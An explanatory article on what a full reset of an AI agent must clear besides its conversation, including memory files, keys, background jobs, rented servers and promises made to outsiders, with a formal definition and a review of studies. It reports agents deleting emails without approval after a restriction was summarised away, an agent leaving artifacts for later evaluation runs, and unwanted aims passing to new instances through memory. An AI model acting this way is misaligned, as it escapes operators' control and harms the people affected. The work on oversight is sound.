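# What a complete reset of an AI agent must remove beyond its context window

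## What an AI agent is made of and what an ordinary reset clears

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on other computer systems. People use agents to write and test code, manage servers, answer customers and do research online, and some of this work lasts for hours or weeks. Over that time, an agent leaves behind a conversation, notes on a disk, access keys, running programs, rented machines and promises to outsiders. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it, will sometimes want to stop and start again. A reset is any operation the operator performs that is meant to end the influence of one stretch of work, or run, before the next begins.

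The easiest way to reset an agent is to clear its conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command for this is `/clear`, and Anthropic lists `/reset` as another name for it. A reset gives a fresh start if the old run affects later events only through what the operator chose to keep. Whether clearing the conversation achieves this depends on what else the run changed.

### The model, the context and the software around them

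*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, distinguishes three layers in which developers have placed an agent's abilities: weights, context and harness. The weights are the numbers that make up the model. They hold what the model learned in training and stay the same while the agent works. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment. It has to fit in a context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), up to one million for Claude Code. The harness is ordinary software around the model. It prepares the text, runs the tools and controls what the model can read.

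Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how these parts work together in Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working directory and permissions, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates more text.
3. That text contains either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command.
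4. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again.

The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. Before that happens it can go round hundreds of times.

The fourth step matters most for resets. Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning that no request relies on a conversation saved on OpenAI's servers, so the harness resends the full history each time. The servers save money by reusing some computation from earlier calls, but only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so this reuse can't supply anything the prompt lacks. An agent seems to remember the morning's work in the afternoon because the harness sends the model the text of that work again. Without that text, the model has no trace of the morning, which is probably why clearing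 the conversation feels like a complete reset.

Even so, a new conversation rarely starts blank. Codex gathers the user's standing instructions from several files and adds them before the first message. Claude Code also loads notes from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each session begins with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of `MEMORY.md`, a file where the agent has saved what it learned. An agent's stored memory consists of the notes, summaries, files and databases that software can load into a later context. In *Memorix*, a proposal for managing such material, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) also count the patches, intermediate results and tool outputs that agents leave in a project directory, because later sessions often reread them.

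### From a line of text to a running server

Suppose an operator asks an agent to put a web application online, and the agent needs a server. The model outputs a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool, such as `create_server`, and arguments, such as a size and a region. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own; it emits a request, and other code performs the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, with the code running on the application's side.

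The harness checks whether its permission settings allow the request, and may stop to ask a person. It then runs a small program that sends an instruction over the internet to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers. The program includes a credential, which is a key, token, password or session that lets its holder act on a system. The provider checks the credential, reserves a machine, records it under the operator's account and starts charging for it. It sends back an identifier and a network address for the server. The harness adds both to the context, so the model has them at its next call.

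From this point on, the server runs independently of the conversation, which the provider has never seen. It stays up because the provider's records list it as active and somebody is paying for it. If the operator deletes the conversation, the server keeps running and the bill keeps growing. Deletion can even make cleanup harder, because the server's identifier may have appeared only in the deleted text, and the operator then has to search the account to find out what the agent made.

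Where a tool runs also affects how an operator can delete the data it stores. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the operator's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. An operator can wipe its own disks, but to delete anything on another company's machines it has to use whatever means of deletion that company offers.

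### Six layers of what a run leaves behind

The rented server belongs to one of six layers. They differ in where they physically sit and in who is able to delete them.

| Layer | Example | Where it lives | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The messages, file contents and command outputs of a debugging session | In the harness's working memory, usually with a transcript on disk; the model provider receives a copy at each call | The operator, apart from any copy the provider keeps |
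| Stored memory | A file of lessons from earlier sessions | On the operator's disk, or in a database | The operator, and often the agent |
| Credentials | A key to a cloud account | In a settings file or password store, with a matching record at the service that issued it | Anyone with access can delete a copy; only the issuing service, or an account holder acting through it, can make the key stop working |
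| Running processes | A script that checks a website every five minutes | In the memory of whichever machine runs it, sometimes with an entry in a scheduler | Whoever administers that machine |
| Provisioned infrastructure | A rented server, or an account the agent opened | In a provider's data centre and in the provider's account records | The account holder, or the provider |
| Commitments | A delivery date that the agent emailed to a customer | In the customer's inbox and in the customer's plans | Nobody alone: the operator can keep the promise or negotiate, and the customer can release the operator from it |

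The operator generally has less control over items lower in the table. It can delete a context with one command and without anyone else's cooperation, but it has no authority to delete a promise to a customer.

One leftover often spans several layers. If the agent installed a backup script on the rented server and put a key in the script, the operator has to deal with a process, a piece of infrastructure and a credential. Stopping only the script leaves the server running and the key valid. Deleting the server ends the script and destroys that copy of the key, but the service that issued the key will still accept any other copy.

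### Why operators reset agents

Models perform less well as their context grows. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code*, a guide from April 2026, calls this context rot and explains that the model's attention spreads over more tokens and old, irrelevant material starts to distract it from the current task. Anthropic calls the effect slight but still recommends a new session for each new task because of it.

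Errors also build up, because each output in the agent's loop becomes part of the next input. A wrong guess at ten o'clock is still in the prompt at eleven, along with whatever the agent has since built on it. When an agent has gone down a wrong path, Anthropic advises going back to a point before the failed attempt and giving a better instruction from there, rather than typing a correction underneath, because a correction leaves the failed attempt in the context.

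An agent's aim, meaning what the run is trying to bring about, can also drift. Hours after an operator assigns a task, the agent may be working on something else. This could happen when the context fills up and the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process, and the assignment is among the earliest. Whatever the agent was working on most recently seems likelier to survive. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show how often agents drift.

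Clearing the context works well against context rot and against errors that exist only in the context's text. Drift is harder to fix this way, because an agent that spent an afternoon on the wrong aim may have written that aim into its notes or scheduled a job to serve it. Clearing the context doesn't change the notes or the job.

### Six operations that go by the name of reset

People use the word "reset" for at least six different operations.

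| Operation | Layers it normally touches |
|---|---|
| Starting a new conversation | Context only |
| Compacting a long conversation into a summary | Part of the context |
| Restarting the software | Running processes, though some products carry these over |
| Restoring a saved snapshot | Context, and whichever files the snapshot covers |
| Rebuilding the sandbox | Files and processes inside the sandbox, including any notes and copies of keys there |
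| Retiring the agent | The running agent, plus whatever the operator tracks down and removes |

Starting a new conversation is the mildest of these in Claude Code, because the old one remains available. Anthropic tells users that `/clear` wipes the conversation history and keeps project memory, but the previous session stays on disk as a plain-text transcript, and a user can reopen it with another command. According to Anthropic, reopening it also restores any goal that was active when the session ended and any of its scheduled tasks that haven't expired. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a retention period, and `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts and related state sooner.

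Compaction is more a continuation than a reset, because it condenses the conversation so that the agent can carry on with the same work. The operator also can't always check what was kept. In early versions of Codex, the model wrote an ordinary summary. Now, Bolin reports, OpenAI's servers return a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The operator can pass this item back to the model but can't read it.

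Restarting an agent's software may not stop everything that was running, though most people expect it to. Claude Code's background sessions, for example, keep working with no terminal open. Anthropic explains that when the process behind such a session stops or restarts, shell commands and subagents (further agents that the first one started) running in the background carry over to the next process. To prevent this, an operator has to change a setting. Typing `/exit` while attached to a background session disconnects the user but leaves the session running. Shutting down the computer stops running sessions, but their saved conversations remain, and opening one starts the session again.

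A snapshot can restore only what the software recorded. Zhang and colleagues describe some tools that save the messages and tool outputs at a given step and others that save an entire environment. Claude Code takes a checkpoint before each user prompt, from which the user can restore the conversation, the files or both. According to Anthropic, these checkpoints cover changes the agent made with its file-editing tools but miss files it changed through shell commands and most edits by subagents. They also don't cover remote databases or deployments, so a restored conversation can differ from the current state of those systems.

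A sandbox is a closed-off environment, often a container or a virtual machine, in which the harness runs an agent's commands. Destroying it and building a new one from a clean template removes far more than clearing the context does, because it also deletes every file and process inside. But agents usually have tools that act outside the sandbox. In Codex, the sandbox applies to the built-in tool for shell commands. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to an agent, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. If one of those tools created the server in the earlier example, or if the agent created it over the network from inside the sandbox, replacing the sandbox does not affect the server.

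Retiring an agent should be the most complete operation, but products tend to offer something smaller. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is deleting a background session, which stops the commands and subagents that the session had carried over. The transcript stays on the machine, and the user can resume from it. The stored credentials also keep working, because background sessions share them with the user's other sessions. Some of the agent's output is meant to outlast the session. When a background session has changed code in its own working copy, Claude Code instructs the model to commit the changes before finishing and to push them to the remote repository if there is one. Where the task calls for it, the agent also opens a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the changes, which colleagues may still be reviewing after the operator has deleted the session.

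## What would make a reset a fresh start

Suppose an operator asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent writes a script that emails every customer on a list. It copies the script to a rented server, along with a key to the company's mail account, and sets the server's scheduler to run the script at nine each morning. The operator then clears the conversation and asks the agent to translate a manual. At nine the next morning, the script emails the customers again, including some who have already paid.

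Whether that reset was a fresh start depends on the definition, and the two most natural definitions give the wrong answer.

### Two definitions that miss the emails

The simplest definition of a complete reset, that the context is empty, has problems under either reading of "empty". Almost no agent could meet the definition literally, because its standing instructions remain in the context. If "empty" means only that the earlier conversation is gone, the operator's reset counts as complete even though the emails keep going out. The definition also leaves out saved notes.

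A better definition is that a reset is complete when the next instance behaves like one that had never run. This catches the notes, since an instance that reads them may act differently from a new one. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, requires each test environment to provide a reset for a similar reason. Tasks that inherit hidden state from earlier tasks give results that depend on their order. But the definition misses the emails. The instance translating the manual never uses the mail server, so it translates just as a new instance would, and the reset passes while the emails continue. The definition also can't be applied if the operator retires the agent altogether, because there is no next instance to compare.

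Both definitions cover only the agent, but the script can run without it. A third definition also requires that nothing the earlier run started can still act, unless the operator chose to keep it. If the company wants the reminders, the operator can read the script, check the list and leave the job running. The job then belongs to the retained set, the items that the operator has reviewed and deliberately kept. Anything else that survives is residue, including the same script if nobody decided to keep it.

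Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, reproduced the problem on a small scale by replaying fixed tool calls without a model. Run A asked a local service to write a value after a delay. Run B then began with fresh task state, and the experimenters checked whether the service still held B's starting value. When the two runs shared the service, A's write changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. In the other 50 pairs, A's write took effect immediately and B's setup overwrote it. The count fell to 0 of 200 when each run stored its value under a separate key, and also when the reset waited for A's write to finish, restored the value and checked it.

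The researchers chose the delays and the shared service, so the result of 150 of 200 doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But it shows why fresh task state isn't enough and why the order of cleanup matters. An operator who restores a customer database at 8:55 will find it altered again if a leftover job writes to it at 9:00.

### Borrowing a definition from computer security

Security researchers have had a precise way to express "no influence" for decades. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted to define what it means for one group of a computer's users to have no effect on what another group sees. They called this noninterference. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let wᵤ be the output that user u sees after it. Let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group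 G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

wᵤ = p(w)ᵤ

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains noninterference as an experiment. A user performs an action, looks at the output and tries to work out whether another group issued any commands. If no such experiment can succeed, there is no interference.

For a reset, G is the earlier run. If G′ contains only the next instance, the result is close to the definition based on the next instance's behaviour, and the emails slip through again. Goguen and Meseguer also have a stronger term. They call a group invisible if it interferes with nobody outside itself. A fresh start requires the earlier run to be invisible after the reset, except through the retained set. The following equation puts this in symbols. It is an adaptation of noninterference to agent resets, and Goguen and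 Meseguer did not propose it themselves:

P(E | h, K, x) = P(E | h′, K, x), for every h and h′

- h and h′ are two possible histories of the earlier run, covering everything it did through every tool before the reset. One possible history is a run that did nothing.
- K is the retained set, which is the same on both sides. For the run that did nothing, imagine the operator putting K in place by hand.
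- x is everything else that shapes what comes next and doesn't depend on the earlier run, such as the model, the new task and the reset procedure.
- E stands for the later events. These include what the next instance writes and does, and also the acts of any program, schedule or further agent that the earlier run started.
- P(E | …) is the probability distribution of those events, given the items to the right of the bar.

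In other words, once the retained set is fixed, what the earlier run did makes no difference to later events. The invoice agent does not meet this condition. Let h be the run that scheduled the script, and h′ a run that sent the reminders once and scheduled nothing. If the operator kept nothing from either run, K is the same for both. But an email at nine the next morning is nearly certain after h and very unlikely after h′.

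The adaptation changes the original in two main ways. Goguen and Meseguer describe a deterministic machine, so they can compare single outputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so identical starts can lead to different results, and the adaptation has to compare the probabilities of results instead. Goguen and Meseguer also count only what the system shows its users, whereas E includes emails to people who have never used the system.

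Goguen and Meseguer describe a closer precedent for the retained set, a policy under which two groups may communicate only through a named channel. According to Rushby, their first formalisation of this policy was incorrect, and Haigh and Young later gave the first satisfactory treatment. Rushby's example is an encryption device in which messages from the private side may reach the network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for headers. Deleting every command from the private side would also delete the permitted messages. The equation above avoids this problem by holding K fixed.

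Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Specifying what the operator's review must do is also a separate problem. A fresh start guarantees only that the earlier run has no influence the operator didn't approve. If an operator reads a misleading note and keeps it anyway, the reset still counts as a fresh start, even though the next run begins with that note.

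### Why exact equality is an ideal

No real run satisfies the equation exactly. An agent that worked for a day has spent money and filled logs, and people remember the emails it sent them. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a proposal for training agents on phones, calls a "perfectly clean state" unrealistic. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, too long to repeat after every training episode, so the system just returns to the home screen and performs a hard reset from time to time. Even a hard reset can't undo a social media post.

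An operator couldn't confirm exact equality either, because, as Casheekar and Tangirala point out, nobody can list every consequence of a run that had access to open systems. They recommend declaring a boundary and then checking the routes that cross it: processes, queues, callbacks, credentials, shared stores, external accounts, public artifacts and retained memory. For each route, the evaluator either blocks it and verifies the block, follows the effect until its result is known, or shows that the remaining effect is too small to change the conclusion.

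The operator of an agent can relax the equation in the same spirit. It can state which systems and what period E covers, and then accept a small difference, ε, in the probability of any event A that it cares about:

|P(A | h, K, x) − P(A | h′, K, x)| ≤ ε

Here A might be "a customer receives an email that nobody requested". Testing can only put an upper limit on the probability of A. If A never happens in 200 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit may be acceptable for a stray log entry, but it is far too high for a payment.

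### Requested code and a public post

Suppose an operator asks an agent for a payment module, reviews the code and merges it. Every later run will read that code and build on it, so the earlier run affects what happens next. The reset can still be a fresh start because the code belongs to K.

A problem arises if the operator keeps more than it reviewed. The same commit might contain a build script line that downloads a file from a server the agent rented. If K means "whatever is in the repository", it includes that line, and the equation treats the line's effects as approved. So K must include only the items the operator reviewed. Then two histories, one with the extra line and one without it, can have the same K but lead to different later events, so the reset correctly fails the test.

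A public post is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent recommends a software library on a public forum. After the reset, the next instance searches the web for help with a similar problem, finds the post and installs the library. By the equation, the reset was not a fresh start, even though the operator never chose to keep the post and may be unable to remove it.

The page still counts as residue even though any agent could have found it, because it would not exist without the earlier run. If public pages were exempt, a run could pass anything to its successor by publishing it. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, about an agent that left instructions and artifacts during an evaluation, which later runs of the evaluation found and used. An operator can ask the forum to delete the post, or stop the next instance from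 reading it. If neither works, the operator should record the post as remaining residue.

### Telling carry-over from recurrence

Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a slow set of software tests. Partway through, it decides it needs a larger server and rents one. The operator deletes the server, the notes, the keys and the conversation, then gives the same task to a new instance. Within an hour, the new instance also decides to rent a larger server.

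The reset may not have failed, because the model and the task are the same and the new run may have arrived at the same aim independently. This is called recurrence. In carry-over, the earlier aim affects later events through residue, such as a note the operator missed. Recurrence is compatible with the equation, because the new run is just as likely to form the aim whatever the earlier run did. Carry-over violates the equation by making later events depend on what the earlier run did.

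The operator needs to know whether it is facing carry-over or recurrence, because the remedies differ. It can stop carry-over by finding and removing what the reset left behind. Deleting more won't prevent recurrence, so the operator has to change the task, the instructions, the agent's permissions or the model.

A single new run can't settle the matter, but a set of control runs can:

1. Decide in advance what counts as the aim, for example "asks for a server larger than the current one", and how long to watch for it.
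2. Let an earlier run happen, reset it, start a new instance and record whether the aim appears.
3. For the control, build the same environment from clean templates, with new accounts and keys, so that no earlier run has ever touched it. Put the retained set in place by hand, and use the same model version, settings and task.
4. Repeat both versions many times, and have somebody who doesn't know which is which judge the results.
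5. Compare what programs and accounts did as well, because a leftover job can serve the old aim even if the new instance never thinks of it.

In a hypothetical example, the aim appears in 12 of 40 control runs and in 32 of 40 runs after a reset. The 30 percent rate in the control runs reflects recurrence, and the additional 50 percentage points after a reset suggest carry-over. If the aim had appeared in only 13 of the 40 runs after a reset, the result would show no sign of carry-over, although 40 runs are too few to rule out a small effect. To find the source of carry-over, the operator can remove one leftover at a time and repeat the comparison.

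Each of the 40 resets needs its own earlier run, because 40 new instances that all read the same leftover file amount to one case. Casheekar and Tangirala likewise count each connected pair of runs as a single unit. A public post can also contaminate the control runs, since an instance in a clean environment can still find it on the web. The operator has to either block the page or finish the controls before the earlier run publishes anything.

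Casheekar and Tangirala also used two simpler checks. In one, run A scheduled no write, and in the other, run B went first. Run A had no effect on run B in either check. Reversing the order is especially simple because nothing can carry over from a run that hasn't happened yet.

### How research on persistent agents divides up what survives

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task, and divides this state into three layers.

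| Layer in the survey | What it contains | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Object state | What the agent carries forward: past events, facts, preferences, skills, open tasks, conditions for acting later | The customer list and the nine o'clock schedule |
| Governance envelope | What determines whether an item may influence an action, and how to repair it: permission, scope, credentials, origin, means of deletion and rollback | The mail key, and the record of who asked for reminders and for which customers |
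| External commitments | Effects in the outside world that the agent doesn't fully own: messages, payments, files, database rows | The emails already sent |

These three sort items by each item's role, unlike the six layers in the previous section. The survey also uses "commitment" more broadly, so a new database row counts as an external commitment even if nobody outside relies on it. The scheme has no separate place for the rented server, although the server is both an effect in the outside world and the machine that keeps the schedule running.

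The governance envelope helps in thinking about what a reset should keep. To decide whether to keep the invoice script, an operator needs to know who requested it, which customers it was meant for and whether the permission still holds. If that information existed only in the conversation, clearing the conversation deletes it but leaves the script in place.

Research has concentrated on retrieving and writing stored state. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing. Only 72 address authority, meaning what permits an item to influence an action, and only 27 provide a way to roll back decisions based on bad state. None reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. Ding and colleagues describe these counts as scoping estimates, not a census of the field. But most of their searches targeted topics such as authority and rollback,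 so the shortage probably doesn't come from searching only the literature on memory.

The figure of 27 is generous for resets because it combines three operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider it almost certainly too high for the last, which an operator would need if the agent's job affects outsiders.

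The paper also considers the objection that rollback may be rare because most agent state is disposable. For example, an agent can overwrite an outdated plan. The paper accepts this for short-lived state and limits its claim to state that is both retained and consequential, as in the invoice job.

### When resetting makes safety rules trivial

Ding and colleagues propose five rules for agents that keep state:

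- A record may influence an action only under a permission that is still in force.
- The permitted uses of a record never widen silently.
- Deleting a record also deletes the copies derived from it.
- Summaries keep enough information about their sources for somebody to check them.
- Every action can be traced back to the records that justified it.

They say that an agent that resets between tasks satisfies all five "vacuously". A rule about every surviving record is true when no record survives, because there is no record that could break it.

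A reset is a fresh start only if nothing from the agent's earlier work remains. Suppose an agent uses a script to email invoice reminders to customers. If the operator clears only the conversation, the script, its customer list and the mail key remain. If the finance manager withdraws permission for the reminders on Tuesday, the script will still send them on Wednesday without permission. If a customer asks the company to delete an address, the copy in the script's list is easy to miss.

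Ding and colleagues describe a stricter reset, after which nothing the agent retained can authorise a later action. Ordinary resets do much less. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) counted six channels through which one coding agent persisted through a context reset, although this is a single author's inventory, taken from the inside.

Even the stricter reset can break the rule about tracing actions. The invoice emails remain sent after the reset erases every record inside the agent. If the conversation was the only link between those emails and the original request, clearing it made them untraceable. To explain the emails to a customer later, the operator needs a log that the reset doesn't erase.

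## Conversation context, stored memory and what the model has learned

Many tasks are too long to fit in a context window, so developers have built ways to move text out of the context and bring it back later. These methods also let text from an earlier run return after the operator has cleared the context.

### How text leaves the context and comes back

When the harness compacts a long conversation, anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. In *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work across compactions, the harness prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another agent" that covers progress, key decisions, constraints and remaining steps. The harness then builds a new context from the original task, this summary and the agent's latest action with its result.

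Such a summary should preserve the run's aim, but it may lose the limits on that aim. In one test in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the task included three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of them, and further compactions dropped more. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for permission before acting. The agent complied until the harness compacted the conversation. The summary left out the restriction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted emails without approval. Compaction can therefore leave the agent with a more harmful aim than the one the user assigned.

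Clearing the context does remove a summary that exists only there. Text saved elsewhere can return by several routes, which Zhang and colleagues describe:

- **Rule files**, such as `AGENTS.md`. The harness inserts them in full before the first message, along with any files they import. Rules in a subdirectory load only when the agent opens something in that directory.
- **Skills**, which are saved procedures. The harness inserts their names and descriptions, and the agent fetches the full text if it looks relevant.
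- **Ordinary files**, including task lists and notes in a shared workspace. These enter the context only when the agent opens them.
- **Searchable stores.** Software looks for saved passages similar to the current request and adds them to the prompt.

Task lists need particular care in a reset because an unfinished item is already a goal, and a new instance that opens the list may carry on with the old run's work.

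Searchable stores are harder to clean because the model writes most of what they contain. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes this process in mem0, a widely used memory layer. When new messages arrive, the software retrieves related memories and gives both to a model, which writes new memories such as extracted facts and session summaries. The software stores each new memory with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and makes it searchable. It later retrieves these memories for the model to use when writing more. In one test, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 derived memories.

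A file can also sit unused for a long time before it has any effect. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Code reads a rule file named `CLAUDE.md` but ignores the same text in `AGENTS.md`. The agent followed a rule about file headers in four of four runs when the rule was in `CLAUDE.md`, and in none when it was in `AGENTS.md`. An old `AGENTS.md` could therefore remain through months of apparently clean sessions and take effect when somebody opens the project with a different agent that reads it.

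Some agents begin each session by reading notes from earlier sessions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a default `AGENTS.md` that includes the sentence "You wake up fresh each session." The file instructs the agent to first read descriptions of itself and its user, along with its notes from today and yesterday. In a direct chat with its user, the agent must also read its long-term memory.

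### Agents that keep almost everything in files

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, take this design about as far as it can go. Their harness doesn't let a conversation build up. It constructs the context again at each step from the files in the agent's workspace and a short list of recent actions:

cₜ = g(Fₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is the context at step t, Fₜ is the set of files in the workspace, and the a's are the last k actions, where k is about 10 in practice. The function g is a fixed procedure that turns these into a prompt. The files hold plans, progress markers and intermediate results.

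Emptying this agent's context removes a record of about ten actions. The changes those actions made to the files remain, and the harness builds a new context from them at the next step. To reset this agent, the operator has to replace the workspace.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the files matter by asking agents to read and summarise 80 papers. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent covered all 80 in every run. When the researchers replaced the file state with compressed prompts, the average fell to 27.7. With a smaller open model, it fell from 67.1 to 3.2. These figures measure task completion rather than forgetting, but they suggest that most of what lets the agent continue is in the files.

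In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 independent agents, running on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours without assigning them a task. Every hour, the software reset each agent's session and returned the island to its original condition. To preserve continuity, it kept the workspace, which included a log of past events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The agents added to these files throughout and rarely deleted anything.

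Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. The researchers then edited the memory files. Deleting the entries on a technique made an agent worse at the task that required it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. The researchers had not modified the coding assistant itself, so both the skill and the mistake must have come from the files and survived the hourly resets.

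Inherited text can affect an agent's general manner as well as its skills. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulated community. The researchers gave one agent the memory store and conversation history of another, but left its persona, the written description of its character, unchanged. They let the community run for another 24 hours, then made the reverse transplant. Both times, the agent behaved like the one whose history it had received. Its wording was also closer to that agent's in every turn compared, 45 of 45 in one transplant and 43 of 43 in the other. Because the researchers moved the memory store and the history together, the result doesn't separate their effects.

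Notes alone probably carry less than this. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models did worse when one agent had to brief the next. A chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent had after roughly four of the experiment's "lives". A note by an agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss, which suggests that much of it came from the quality of the notes. This loss is not a reliable substitute for a reset, though, because the next instance may lose most of what its predecessor understood and still keep a one-line instruction.

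### Why deleting a note may leave its content behind

Ding and colleagues call their rule about derived copies deletion propagation. Under this rule, deleting a record is complete only when the record is gone and nothing derived from it, directly or through other derived items, still carries its content.

Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section saves the note "Customer 114 ignores first reminders. Always send two." The customer complains, and the operator deletes the note on Friday, but by then its content is in three other places.

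| Where the content survives | What is there | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The weekly summary | "Slow payers such as customer 114 need two reminders" | Rebuilding the summary from the remaining notes |
| The search index | The note's embedding, which the software has marked as deleted but not erased | Purging the entry from the index file |
| Another agent's task list | "Monday: second reminder to customer 114" | Deleting the task in that agent's workspace |

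On Monday, the second agent emails the customer again. A search for the note's exact wording finds neither the summary nor the task. The summary is also likely to be an input to next week's, so its content can persist there after the operator deletes the original. The index entry is less urgent because ordinary searches skip it, but the information is still on the disk.

*Forget the Lineage* lists several such leftovers in real storage. Deleted database rows remain in free pages of the file until the database overwrites them. Vector indexes mark entries as deleted but keep them, and backups keep everything. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

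Some systems don't try to delete memories. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deletion from forgetting, which makes a memory less detailed or harder to retrieve but keeps some version of it. Kumiho, one system in that survey, keeps every past version of a memory for auditing and hides the outdated ones from normal retrieval. An operator who presses "forget" in such a system may wrongly believe the text is gone.

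*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which deleting only the raw record left as much recoverable from the summaries as deleting nothing. Three other methods reduced recovery to zero on both models tested because they acted on the summary itself: rewriting it from cleaned material, deleting it along with the record, and replacing it with a marker that something had been removed.

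All of these methods require the operator to find the copies. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares an agent that never saw a piece of information with one that saw it and then had the record deleted. When the software had recorded the sources of each summary, it could retire every summary based on the deleted record and rebuild it from the remaining records. The agent then recovered none of the deleted information. But the summaries in this test came from a simple, predictable transformation with complete records of its sources. *AfterDeleteBench* doesn't claim the same result for summaries that a model writes in its own words, or for systems that track sources incompletely.

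An operator who looks for copies by reading can also miss some. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking all descendants, which may include cached plans, edited rules and skills as well as summaries. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), models summarised hostile conversations into text that a toxicity classifier rated as clean, but the summaries still pushed later agents towards toxic behaviour.

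Clearing a whole memory store is often easier than deleting one note from it, because the operator can start with an empty store and add back only the items it has reviewed, without tracing where each sentence came from. The operator still has to deal with backups and with copies held by other agents.

### Whether new instances adopt inherited aims

Several experiments have tested whether a new instance takes up an aim that it finds in an old transcript or note.

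In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts using a simulated stock-trading task from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). The agent has one assigned goal, such as maximising profit, while messages from stakeholders push it towards another, such as reducing emissions. The drift score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that suit the assigned goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that suit the other.

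Every newer model tested showed close to 0 drift from the assigned goal over 30 steps when it worked from the beginning, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and GPT-5-mini did so only when explicitly instructed to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

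In a longer variant, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the stocks that the earlier agent had bought under the old goal.

Menon and colleagues also tried changing the instructions without clearing the transcript. They had a model work towards profit for 15 steps, then edited the same model's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, to assign emissions reduction instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. For at least some models, a reset therefore has to clear the context as well as replace the instructions.

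These results come from ten random variations of the trading task and a choice between two goals. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered much better from an inherited transcript. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual rankings probably matter less than the finding that inherited drift depended heavily on the model and the setting.

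Stored notes are a more serious problem for resets because they remain after the operator clears the transcript. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a harmful or unwanted aim could pass it to a later agent that had no such aim. They used 20 scenarios and 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each scenario, the first agent could not yet act on its aim, for example because it lacked a permission. The second agent had a neutral prompt, an unrelated task and the ability to carry out the action. It received the first agent's memory store but not its conversation.

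The aim reached the second agent and led to the action in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the aim explicitly, and in 18 percent when the prompt described only the agent's values and left it to work out an aim. Results varied widely between models. With the explicit prompt, this happened in 21 percent of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 85 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

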